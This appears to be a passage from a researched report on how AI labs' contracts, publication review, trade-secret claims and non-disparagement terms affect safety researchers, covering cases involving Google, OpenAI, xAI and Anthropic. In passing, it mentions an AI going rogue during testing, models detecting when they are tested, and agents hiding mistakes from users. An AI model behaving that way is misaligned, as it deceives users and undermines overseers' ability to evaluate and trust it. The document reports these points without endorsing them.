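Contributors have to work out for themselves which version they need, which for an AI lab's employee can mean applying the section 2870 test without a lawyer. An engineer who wrongly accepts the individual version gives the project a false assurance and may be held responsible for it. Asking for the corporate version means telling the lab about the work. A project that an engineer starts alone has no such check, so an ownership problem may go unnoticed until someone important wants to use the code.

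Google also restricts which outside projects its staff can help. According to Google's *Common rules*, staff can sign only contributor agreements that the company has already cleared. They generally cannot contribute to projects whose licences prevent Google from using them, such as those that forbid commercial use. The forbidden licences include the Hippocratic License, which prohibits uses that violate human rights. A safety researcher who wanted to stop companies from misusing a tool might well choose such a licence. Google staff could then improve the tool only with special permission, if at all.

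An employee's job can also be at stake. Justin Poehnelt built a popular open-source tool that lets AI agents operate Google's Workspace office software. Poehnelt writes on his personal website that Google fired him in April 2026, but he gives no reason. Huxiu's *谷歌工程师开发爆火开源项目被开除 理念超前反被公司颠覆* (2026), a Chinese repost of a blog article, reports that Google's lawyers objected to his use of the company's branding without approval. Poehnelt reportedly believed that managers feared the tool would disrupt Google's existing business. The reason for the dismissal remains uncertain. The case also differs from independent safety work, because the tool wasn't meant for safety, building tools for developers was part of Poehnelt's job, and the code sat in one of Google's official GitHub accounts.

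### Review of research papers

Google reviews papers separately from code, and the review at Google DeepMind reportedly became stricter in 2025. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) summarises an April 2025 Financial Times report based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They described more bureaucracy and tougher vetting, which they said was meant to protect the company's lead in AI. Researchers needed several approvals and had to hold certain papers back for six months, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely.

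A company that delays papers about how to build better models is protecting a commercial secret, and safety research could continue without them. Two other complaints bear more directly on safety, because much safety research consists of finding weaknesses in models. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

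Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning security researcher, left Google DeepMind a few weeks before the Financial Times report. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over the previous several years, and that Carlini had managed to publish only through a "willingness to just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". Carlini thinks research on security flaws should be open by default, and that scientific papers should not contain "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". Carlini chose not to publish the details of these complaints, so outsiders can't judge whether DeepMind had good reasons in particular cases.

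Carlini then joined Anthropic, after talking with people there for more than 20 hours. The company seemed to treat safety work as publishable research and keep its work on training better models private. But Carlini had received "some special treatment" and did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances, so the account is weak evidence of how Anthropic treats other staff.

Staff at OpenAI and Meta have made similar complaints. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* summarises a Wired report in which four people said that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. At least two employees left partly for this reason, including the data scientist Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad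 light*, he wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope.

*A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, by Huang and Weinberg, reported that Meta had added a review step for papers from FAIR, its fundamental AI research lab. Meta denied that it had prevented anyone from publishing, according to heise online's *FAIR*. On its face, the confidentiality clause that every xAI employee signs is stricter than a review step.

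### TransformerLens, a tool from between two jobs

Some safety tools come from people who have left a lab. Neel Nanda left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research and wrote TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying language models. Researchers can use it to record the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, then change or remove some of them and see how the output changes. For example, they can switch off one component to test whether it produces a certain answer.

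In the documentation for TransformerLens, Nanda explains that after leaving Anthropic, "I got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". Good tools existed for running and training models, but Nanda wanted one for exploring them, with as little delay as possible between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result. Nanda describes only the tools available to outsiders and doesn't mention an employment contract, so this account is not evidence that Anthropic's terms had prevented the project. In a podcast interview with Nanda, Filan (2023) noted that Nanda was about to join DeepMind's interpretability team, so the period of independence was fairly short.

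### The case for review and its costs

Google has good reasons to review code before its staff publish it. Engineers can accidentally leave internal code names, file paths or colleagues' email addresses in a project. Google warns them in particular against uploading personal configuration files, which it calls "a classic way to leak confidential information". Review also lets a company spot conflicts of interest, such as an engineer wanting to sell a testing tool to a competitor.

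Safety research raises a further problem because its findings can be dangerous. A paper on how to get past a model's safeguards could help attackers if it appears before the lab has fixed the flaw. A test of whether a model can explain how to make a biological weapon might contain some of that information. A researcher working alone at weekends may judge these risks poorly and may also be keen to publish first.

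These reasons justify a check by someone who understands the danger, and perhaps a delay while the lab fixes the flaw, but they don't justify holding a paper back because it makes the company's model look bad. The same reviewers may consider both the danger and the company's image, so a researcher who is refused without reasons, as Martin was, can't tell which one led to the refusal. Carlini's distinction between publishing safety research and keeping product work private is sensible, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases, such as a finding that a lab's newest model fails a safety test, which is useful to both other researchers and the lab's competitors.

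Delay can do as much damage as refusal. Poulson got most of what he asked for, but too late. If a paper about a flaw in a current model is delayed by six months, the lab may have replaced the model by then.

Martin's impression was that colleagues at Google either gave up their outside projects or carried on without review. He admitted skipping review himself for small fixes, because he contributed single changes to dozens of projects, and said Google then banned him from both of its approval processes. *Common rules* now lets staff contribute to most public projects without review, which removes much of that burden, but they still don't own what they contribute.

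## What a former employer can claim after a researcher leaves: Whitewater v. Alleshouse

An engineer who leaves a lab no longer needs its approval for side projects. But a holdover clause, which extends invention assignment to work done after the job ends, could give the lab whatever the engineer makes next. Whitewater v. Alleshouse, a dispute over surfing machines, is the leading decision on such clauses under California law.

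### The dispute

Richard Alleshouse was new to the field when he joined Wave Loch in 2007. The company made water-park rides that let people surf on a sheet of water flowing over a surface. He became product manager for one ride, worked on a second, and joined discussions about a half-pipe ride that Wave Loch decided not to build.

About a year after joining, he signed a contract that assigned to the company any invention he made with its time, materials or facilities, any "resulting from or suggested by" his work, and any "in any way connected to any subject matter" within its existing or contemplated business. His duty to assign these inventions continued after the agreement ended, with no time limit.

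In July 2012 Alleshouse asked a lawyer, Yong Yeh, what the contract required of him. A few days later the two discussed starting a company. Alleshouse's last day at Wave Loch was 3 August, and the next day he began a notebook of product ideas. By the end of October he and Yeh had filed the applications that led to three patents on surfing rides and their nozzles.

Whitewater, which had taken over Wave Loch's rights, sued in 2017. It demanded Alleshouse's share of the patents and asked the court to remove Yeh as an inventor. If it won on both points, it would own the patents alone and could enforce them against the company the two men had founded.

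The trial judge ruled for Whitewater on both. He held that section 2870 allows an employer to claim inventions made after a job ends if they relate to its business, and cited *Cadence* in support. He wrote that "common sense" showed that these inventions resulted from Alleshouse's work at Wave Loch. He also thought the clause did not restrain Alleshouse from working in the field, because it only required him to hand over certain inventions.

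The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from across the United States, reversed the decision in November 2020. The ruling depends on two facts that both sides had accepted by then: Alleshouse had conceived the inventions after leaving and had used none of Wave Loch's confidential information.

### Why the clause was void

California Business and Professions Code section 16600 voids any contract that restrains someone "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind", with a few exceptions that did not apply here, which is why California courts do not enforce noncompetes. Whitewater's clause did not ban Alleshouse from any job. But in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court had held that a contract can "restrain" people without prohibiting their work, and that a restraint on former employees is not lawful just because it is reasonable.

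The Federal Circuit therefore considered how the clause would affect Alleshouse's career. His best prospects were in water rides, because he had experience there. If he stayed in the field, he would have to give his inventions to Wave Loch for the rest of his life, wherever in the world he worked. A new employer would lose the benefit of his patents, and Wave Loch could sue it for using them. The clause applied even if Wave Loch's work had only suggested the idea. The court concluded that this was a substantial restraint.

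A shorter time limit might not have saved the clause. The court relied on three earlier decisions in which federal trial judges in California struck down clauses that lasted only one year. One of these, from 2009, involved a contract that presumed any invention a former employee disclosed within a year of leaving had been made during their employment.

Whitewater also argued that section 2870 must permit such clauses, since it lets employers claim inventions related to their business. The court disagreed because section 2870 refers only to employees and employers, not former ones, and it saw no sign that the legislature had inventions after employment in mind. On Whitewater's reading, a former employer could claim more inventions each time it entered a new line of business. That would matter a great deal to researchers who have left frontier labs, since the labs keep taking up new subjects.

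The trial judge had relon the dispute between Stanford and Roche, in which a company's assignment clause prevailed over a university's. The Federal Circuit pointed out that the researcher in that case had signed as a visitor to the company, not as its employee. Section 16600 limits employment contracts much more strictly than dealings between businesses. It may therefore give less protection to an academic who signs a visitor's agreement to study a lab's model than to the lab's former staff.

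### What the decision leaves open

No California appeals court had decided the question, so the Federal Circuit had to predict how the state's Supreme Court would rule. That prediction does not bind California courts, although it fits their general hostility to noncompetes.

The decision does not cover a holdover clause limited to inventions that use the former employer's confidential information. Hunton says such clauses still seem enforceable, and suggests employers put them with the confidentiality terms to make their purpose clear. The court also did not decide whether a judge could enforce part of an overbroad clause, because Whitewater had not argued this in time.

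Whitewater warned that dishonest employees could save their best ideas until after they left. The court replied that employers might deal with this in other ways, such as requiring staff to disclose inventions or suing for breach of the duty of loyalty, neither of which Whitewater had done. If an employee has an idea on the job and then resigns, the employer can still enforce the ordinary assignment clause.

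According to Hunton, an employer generally can't avoid section 16600 by choosing another state's law in a contract with someone who works in California. The section does not protect Google DeepMind's staff in London, where courts can enforce a reasonable noncompete.

### An evaluation tool started the next month

Suppose a safety researcher leaves a California lab in March and in April starts an open-source tool that tests whether AI agents hide their mistakes from users. The researcher uses public models and published methods. Under *Whitewater*, the lab probably can't claim the tool just because it relates to the lab's business or because the researcher's old job suggested the idea. The code isn't a work made for hire, since the researcher no longer works there, so the researcher can probably release it without the lab's permission.

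In March, the lab would probably have owned any invention in the same tool, even if the researcher had built it at home. Ownership therefore depends heavily on when the researcher had the idea. Alleshouse's notebook began the day after he left, and Whitewater did not dispute the timing on appeal. A researcher who had sketched the tool's design in March, or discussed it with colleagues, would be in a much weaker position.

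A public record of each change to the code would help show when the work began, but a nearly finished tool that appears within days of the researcher leaving would raise suspicion. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a 2019 case in which a new self-driving car company demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after its founder left a competitor. The competitor's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the judge treated this as evidence that the company had used stolen code. The argument would be weaker against a small evaluation tool, especially now that AI can write much of the code.

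### Skill, published knowledge and trade secrets

Owning the tool does not entitle the researcher to put the lab's secrets in it. But information is not a trade secret if outsiders generally know it or could readily discover it by proper means, so published papers and common knowledge in the field do not qualify. The Federal Circuit also recognised that anyone in Alleshouse's job would have gained "useful, specialized knowledge" of the business apart from anything confidential.

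The researcher can therefore use general skills learned at the lab, such as designing a test that a model can't pass by memorising the answers, deciding how many times to run it, or spotting a grading error. The lab's source code, its unpublished test questions, and the prompts it had found to defeat an unreleased model's safeguards would probably be trade secrets. Reproducing them from memory would not make them the researcher's own.

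Companies may claim more than this. In its complaint against Li, xAI wrote that trade secrets protect "nearly all" of its developments, including its tuning methods and know-how. In a later suit, xAI listed "proprietary safety tuning protocols" among the secrets it accused OpenAI of taking, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. The firm says AI companies tend to include too much in such lists, and that a growing number of courts require them to identify each secret in enough detail for the defendant to respond.

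Knowledge of what does not work is harder to classify. The researcher may remember from internal tests that a popular method for detecting deception fails on larger models, and design the tool to avoid that method. The lab could claim that this uses its secret. If the researcher can show the same failure on a publicly available model, they have a good argument that others could readily discover it. But the lab could reply that the researcher only knew where to look because of the internal tests. A contract may also define confidential information more broadly than trade secret law does.

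California's courts have also rejected the argument, which some states allow, that a former employee will inevitably use a company's secrets in a similar new job. They reasoned that it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a noncompete. Possessing a secret also isn't misappropriation if the person didn't acquire it improperly and hasn't used or disclosed it. A lab therefore can't keep a researcher out of safety evaluation just because the researcher knows how the lab evaluates its own models.

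A lab can more easily prove that someone used its secrets in open-source software than in a rival's AI model. It can compare a public tool with its own code line by line, but it can rarely see whether a competitor's model benefited from a stolen file. In a 2015 case, a judge let a software company's claim proceed partly because the defendant's products had the same bugs as the company's. Open code also helps an honest researcher, because the lab can check that nothing in the tool belongs to it.

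A lab that brought a trade secret claim in bad faith, for instance to punish a critic, might have to pay the researcher's legal fees. Such awards are rare, and most courts require proof both that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the lab had an improper motive. The risk of paying fees is therefore unlikely to deter a lab with even a weak case.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

The Li case is about an engineer's move to a competitor, not safety work, but it shows how quickly a company can act against someone it accuses of taking secrets. Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and helped train its chatbot, Grok. According to xAI, he sold about $7 million of company shares in June and July 2025. On 25 July, the day the last of the money arrived, he allegedly copied confidential files from a work laptop to personal storage. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned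 three days later, and on his last day he certified in writing that he had returned everything.

xAI says it discovered the copying ten days after that in a routine review of security logs. It also says that Li, with a lawyer present, admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken the files and tried to cover his tracks. On 28 August it sued him for breach of contract, trade secret misappropriation, fraud and taking computer data without permission.

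Five days later, the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its temporary order. It required Li to answer xAI's written questions under oath within seven days and to surrender his devices. It also barred him from any role involving generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information was gone.

Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue an order, but worried that complying with parts of it could incriminate Li. According to Li's court filings, the FBI had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. The judge later allowed him to refuse to answer individual questions on self-incrimination grounds. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to him.

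The judge scheduled a December 2025 hearing on whether to impose a longer injunction. There seems to be no published ruling on that injunction or on whether Li is liable, so xAI's account of what he did remains an allegation.

xAI's separate suit against OpenAI has gone badly. In June 2026 the same judge, Rita Lin, dismissed it for a second time and did not let xAI amend it again. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she held, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported. MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026)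 covered xAI's appeal in August. The dismissal doesn't clear Li, because it concerned OpenAI's conduct.

A safety researcher can't infer much from the Li case about publishing a tool built from general knowledge. xAI based its case on copied files and deleted logs, and Li's lawyer did not dispute that the court would issue some kind of order. The court did not have to decide how much of what an engineer remembers is confidential, or whether the public's interest in safety research should count against an injunction.

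The case is more informative about keeping files. A researcher might copy internal test results before leaving, as evidence that the lab had ignored a danger. This motive would be very different from the one xAI attributes to Li, but the lab could still cite the confidential files on the researcher's personal account. Federal law gives some immunity to people who disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected crime, but the immunity does not cover publishing the files or sharing them with other researchers.

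An order like Li's could also stop much of the researcher's later work, including work that used none of the files. The order banned Li from discussing generative AI with competitors' customers. Read literally, that covers everyone who pays for ChatGPT or Claude, and so most of the people a safety researcher would want to work with. Li could not end the ban just by deleting the files, because it lasted until xAI confirmed the deletion or the order expired.

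## OpenAI's exit agreement and the threat to vested equity

xAI needed a judge to restrain Xuechen Li. OpenAI had a way of discouraging critics that did not involve a court. Until May 2024, it told departing staff that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a general release, which contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. It abandoned most of this after the news site Vox (2024) reported on the documents.

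### How the documents worked together

OpenAI gave employees equity as units that entitled them to a share of the company's future profits. Under the incorporation documents of the company that handled the equity, which Vox obtained, former employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. Employees tended to think of vested units as theirs, like salary already paid.

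In a general release, a person usually gives up legal claims against someone else. Employees who noticed the condition when they joined had little reason to expect more. But the release OpenAI gave them when they left also contained the non-disparagement promise and a ban on interfering with the company's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors.

Departing staff also had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". Vox reporter Kelsey Piper wrote, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a breach. People who had signed could not warn colleagues about the release or explain their silence about OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* points out that outsiders could easily mistake this silence for a lack of criticisms.

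The equity terms allowed 60 days to sign, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven. When one person asked for another week to review them, OpenAI replied that it needed the signature within seven days. It told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is very little time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a long contract. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

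OpenAI could also reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, at its "sole and absolute discretion". It decided who could take part in tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash. One former employee refused to sign the first set of papers and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him a new set, which no longer threatened to cancel his units but warned that he could not join future tender offers unless he signed. If he refused, he would keep the units but might never be able to sell them.

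The equity was hard to sell even for people who had signed the release, such as Beth Barnes. Barnes sold it all in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and would have sold earlier if OpenAI had held sales more often. The company did not let Barnes donate the units or give them to another employee.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and Altman's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work). He refused to sign the release. By his own account, he stood to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, or about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal meant he never made the non-disparagement promise, but he still had an ordinary duty of confidentiality. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested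 equity if they criticize publicly* reported that the documents he had signed when he joined still restricted what he could say.

When Vox published its first report on 17 May, OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. When asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

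The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said the company had never used it and that he had not known about it but should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, which was around the time Kokotajlo left.

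On 22 May, Vox published documents that made these explanations harder to accept. Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. Kwon had signed a separation letter that gave staff 60 days to sign the release if they wanted to keep their units, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the release. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether Altman's signature contradicted his statement.

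Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know about the threat to equity. They don't prove it, since executives often sign long documents drafted by lawyers. But they show that the staff who sent the emails about deadlines didn't invent the threat, which came from the company's founding paperwork.

Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the agreements. OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to treat his accusation with caution, but he told Goldman that a large part of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he would lose money if Musk won.

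### What OpenAI withdrew and what it kept

In a memo to former employees in May 2024, OpenAI said that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce their promises not to disparage the company or recruit its staff. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents, and told Vox that the old language "doesn't reflect our values or the company we want to be".

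OpenAI kept non-disparagement clauses that were mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper said these covered OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI. If so, some of the people who knew most about OpenAI's early safety decisions remained bound. Confidentiality duties also stayed in force for everyone.

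The emails releasing people from the agreement varied. In one, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", though that intention could change. In another, it lifted only the promises about disparagement and recruiting. Barnes also noted that the original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both sides, which left the legal status of an email unclear. Under a similar term in Watkins's contract with LSI Logic, a manager's approval had no effect. Still, a judge would probably be reluctant to let OpenAI enforce a promise that it had told someone in writing to disregard.

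OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. This was not a firm promise, and OpenAI kept its discretion over sales. So a former employee who still held units in 2024 could have had a financial reason to stay on good terms with the company, even with the non-disparagement promise gone.

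For a while it was also hard to tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement, and found only five who had said publicly that OpenAI had released them from it. The post listed former employees who had taken senior jobs in AI policy or in testing models, including at the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. Some of them had never signed, but until they said so, outsiders could not know whether an official who assessed OpenAI's models had promised not to criticise the company.

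To get around the secrecy, the post proposed that former OpenAI staff who were free to speak could say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. It modelled the idea on the "warrant canary", a published statement by some internet companies that they have never received a secret government demand for data, which they take down if they receive one.

Piper thought that OpenAI had released nearly everyone. OpenAI had not reliably written to people who signed before 2019, but it released them if they asked. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to Piper before the memo all later said they were free of the promise, and nobody had come forward to say otherwise. This is fairly good evidence, although people willing to talk to a reporter may differ from those who are not. A former employee in the same discussion suggested that most people didn't want to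 attach their names to a controversy.

### Was the promise enforceable?

No court or arbitrator seems to have ruled on OpenAI's release. The main argument against it is that departing staff got nothing new in return. A contract normally needs consideration, meaning each side gives the other something of value, and something a company already owes usually doesn't count. According to Vox, the consideration named in the release was equity that had already vested.

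OpenAI could have answered that it did not yet owe the equity unconditionally. Employees had accepted units on terms that required a general release, so letting them keep the units was worth something. That argument is reasonable for a waiver of legal claims but much weaker for a lifelong ban on criticism, which few people would have expected in a general release. If OpenAI could add any term it liked when an employee left, the original agreement would have had no definite content. The company's position is stronger for the mutual non-disparagement clauses, which it kept, because both sides gave up a right to speak.

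OpenAI's threat to take most of some employees' savings within a week would also have counted against the company, since courts can set aside a contract that one side signed because of an improper threat. An employee who had hired a lawyer and negotiated changes would have had more trouble making this argument.

One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that the non-disparagement clause would be easier to challenge if it stopped a former employee from doing a new job that required criticism of OpenAI. The natural basis for that challenge is section 16600, which the Federal Circuit used to strike down the holdover clause in *Whitewater*. Someone who tests AI models for a living, for example, can't do the work properly without being able to report that OpenAI's model did badly. The argument would help less with a blog post unrelated to the writer's job.

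California's Silenced No More Act (SB 331) also limits non-disparagement clauses directly. Agreements signed since January 2022 can't stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and any other conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. An exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause must include wording that preserves this right. The employer must also tell the employee about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so. These rules for exit agreements don't apply to a negotiated settlement of a claim the employee has already brought.

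Seven calendar days normally include five business days, so OpenAI's deadline may have been just long enough. A bigger limitation for safety researchers is that SB 331 protects only disclosures about unlawful conduct. It would cover a former employee who reported that a lab had concealed injuries it was legally required to report to regulators, but not Kokotajlo's reason for leaving, because a company can behave irresponsibly without breaking any law. As legislators turn more safety practices into legal duties, the statute will protect more of what safety staff want to say.

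OpenAI would probably have struggled to win damages from someone who had made a careful, factual criticism. But it could still have refused to let the critic sell their equity. The critic would then have had to bring a case to get the money, probably in private arbitration.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the memo, 13 current and former AI lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments did not oversee them effectively. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements that let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They thought ordinary whistleblower law did not solve this problem because it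 focuses on illegal activity, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees and two of the seven former ones signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, the only person to sign by name while still working at an AI lab. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

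The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits;
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets;
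- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already met much of the first request, but it had kept its discretion over tender offers. The last request was the most controversial because it asked companies to tolerate some leaks. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

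A company has good reasons to hesitate before promising not to punish a disclosure whose contents it does not yet know. The employee would presumably decide whether the internal process had failed, and might be wrong about the danger or reveal a weakness that criminals could use. But a company that refuses is asking staff to accept its own judgement on whether its products are safe, which is the judgement they may want to challenge. An independent organisation that could examine the confidential evidence would reduce both problems, provided it had the expertise and could act on what it found.

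OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important, and pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline for staff. Google declined to comment. No frontier lab seems to have adopted all four commitments as the signatories wrote them. Some former OpenAI employees also took the matter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, in a complaint that became public in July.

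### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and presents itself as the more cautious company, also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024, after people on LessWrong raised the issue, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged there that Anthropic had included these terms by default in its severance agreements. He called them standard but said the company had come to see their routine use as conflicting with its mission. Anthropic had started removing them at the beginning of June.

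McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied these promises to vested equity. This was the main difference from OpenAI. Severance is usually extra money a company offers someone whose job is ending, often in return for a settlement of claims. An employee who turns it down keeps the pay and shares they have already earned. Severance also provides proper consideration, so the promise is more likely to be binding than the one in OpenAI's release. The pressure to sign can still be considerable for someone who has just lost a job and needs the money.

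Anthropic's agreements were closer to OpenAI's in their secrecy. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic was free to say so, and that he regretted that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. He also promised that the company would not enforce the agreements against people who raised concerns about safety at Anthropic. He did not extend that promise to other criticism, and a former employee might not be sure whether a complaint about the company's lobbying, for example, counted as a safety concern.

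In October 2024, Anthropic added a commitment on non-disparagement clauses to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its public plan for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. Any such clause it offered would have to leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. This nearly granted the first half of the first request in the Right to Warn letter. But Anthropic could revise the policy, so the commitment gave former staff less security than a term in their own contracts would.

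### What leavers could say in 2026

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Markov and Kokotajlo, asked a federal judge to let them take part in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission. According to Goldman, most had worked on AI safety or policy. Under the old release, a filing like this could have put their equity at risk.

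Public criticism became more common in 2026. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned on social media that AI developers sincerely believed their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views when Mills (2026) interviewed him in *Scoop*. The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quoted his advice not to "underestimate the power of this technology".

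Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before any of their equity vests. He left after four, so he had no vested Anthropic equity for the company to threaten. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but was willing to criticise the industry anyway. He could have collected his first Anthropic shares by waiting another two months, so a lab's pay can discourage people from leaving early even without any restriction on speech.

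Evan Hubinger, a current Anthropic employee who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), was almost as blunt. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). A senior researcher whom Anthropic badly wants to keep can probably take more risks than a junior one, so Hubinger's reply is limited evidence of what others at the company could safely say.

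David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at the start of October and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that he had led transparency work on the safety team. Robinson wrote that OpenAI was not careful enough as it "sprints from one launch to the next", and that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup prevent a single mistake from causing a disaster. He later told a radio interviewer that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

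These statements are plainly disparaging, and the 2024 release would have let OpenAI at least argue that Robinson had breached it. Neither he nor Coxon seems to have published an exit agreement, so it is unclear what either man signed. OpenAI publicly responded to the substance of Robinson's statements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, summarised the company's reply that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

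The two men's best-known criticisms were mostly general judgements. Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop an AI from going rogue during testing, but the press had already covered that incident. Coxon told Mills that it was "just a daily fact" that models detect when people are testing them, but labs had also discussed this in public. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried about what pressure to race would do in future.

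To prove that a lab had cut corners, a former employee would need more than this, such as test results, internal warnings or the reasons for releasing a model. Confidentiality clauses still cover most of that material. Robinson could tell readers that OpenAI was not careful enough, and OpenAI could reply that it was improving, but readers had little of the evidence needed to judge between them.

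## Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism in British contracts

Google DeepMind's researchers in Britain promised on joining not to criticise the company, whereas OpenAI asked its staff for such a promise when they left. Many of the DeepMind researchers seem to have paid little attention to the promise until October 2026, when a departing engineer broke it in public.

### How staff noticed the clause

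Sofia Liguori worked at DeepMind in London on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she resigned because of Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that a second researcher's departure drew attention that month, and that the BBC found other staff who had left or were preparing to leave.

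Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and that she had decided to ignore the ban. Her former colleagues then read their own contracts, and many found the same restriction, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026), a Brazilian summary of the Washington Post's report.

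Liguori had criticised the company by name before, while still employed there. She told Bloomberg that managers had answered staff concerns by asking people to trust the leadership, International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) says she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism. But "being sued by Google is different", she said.

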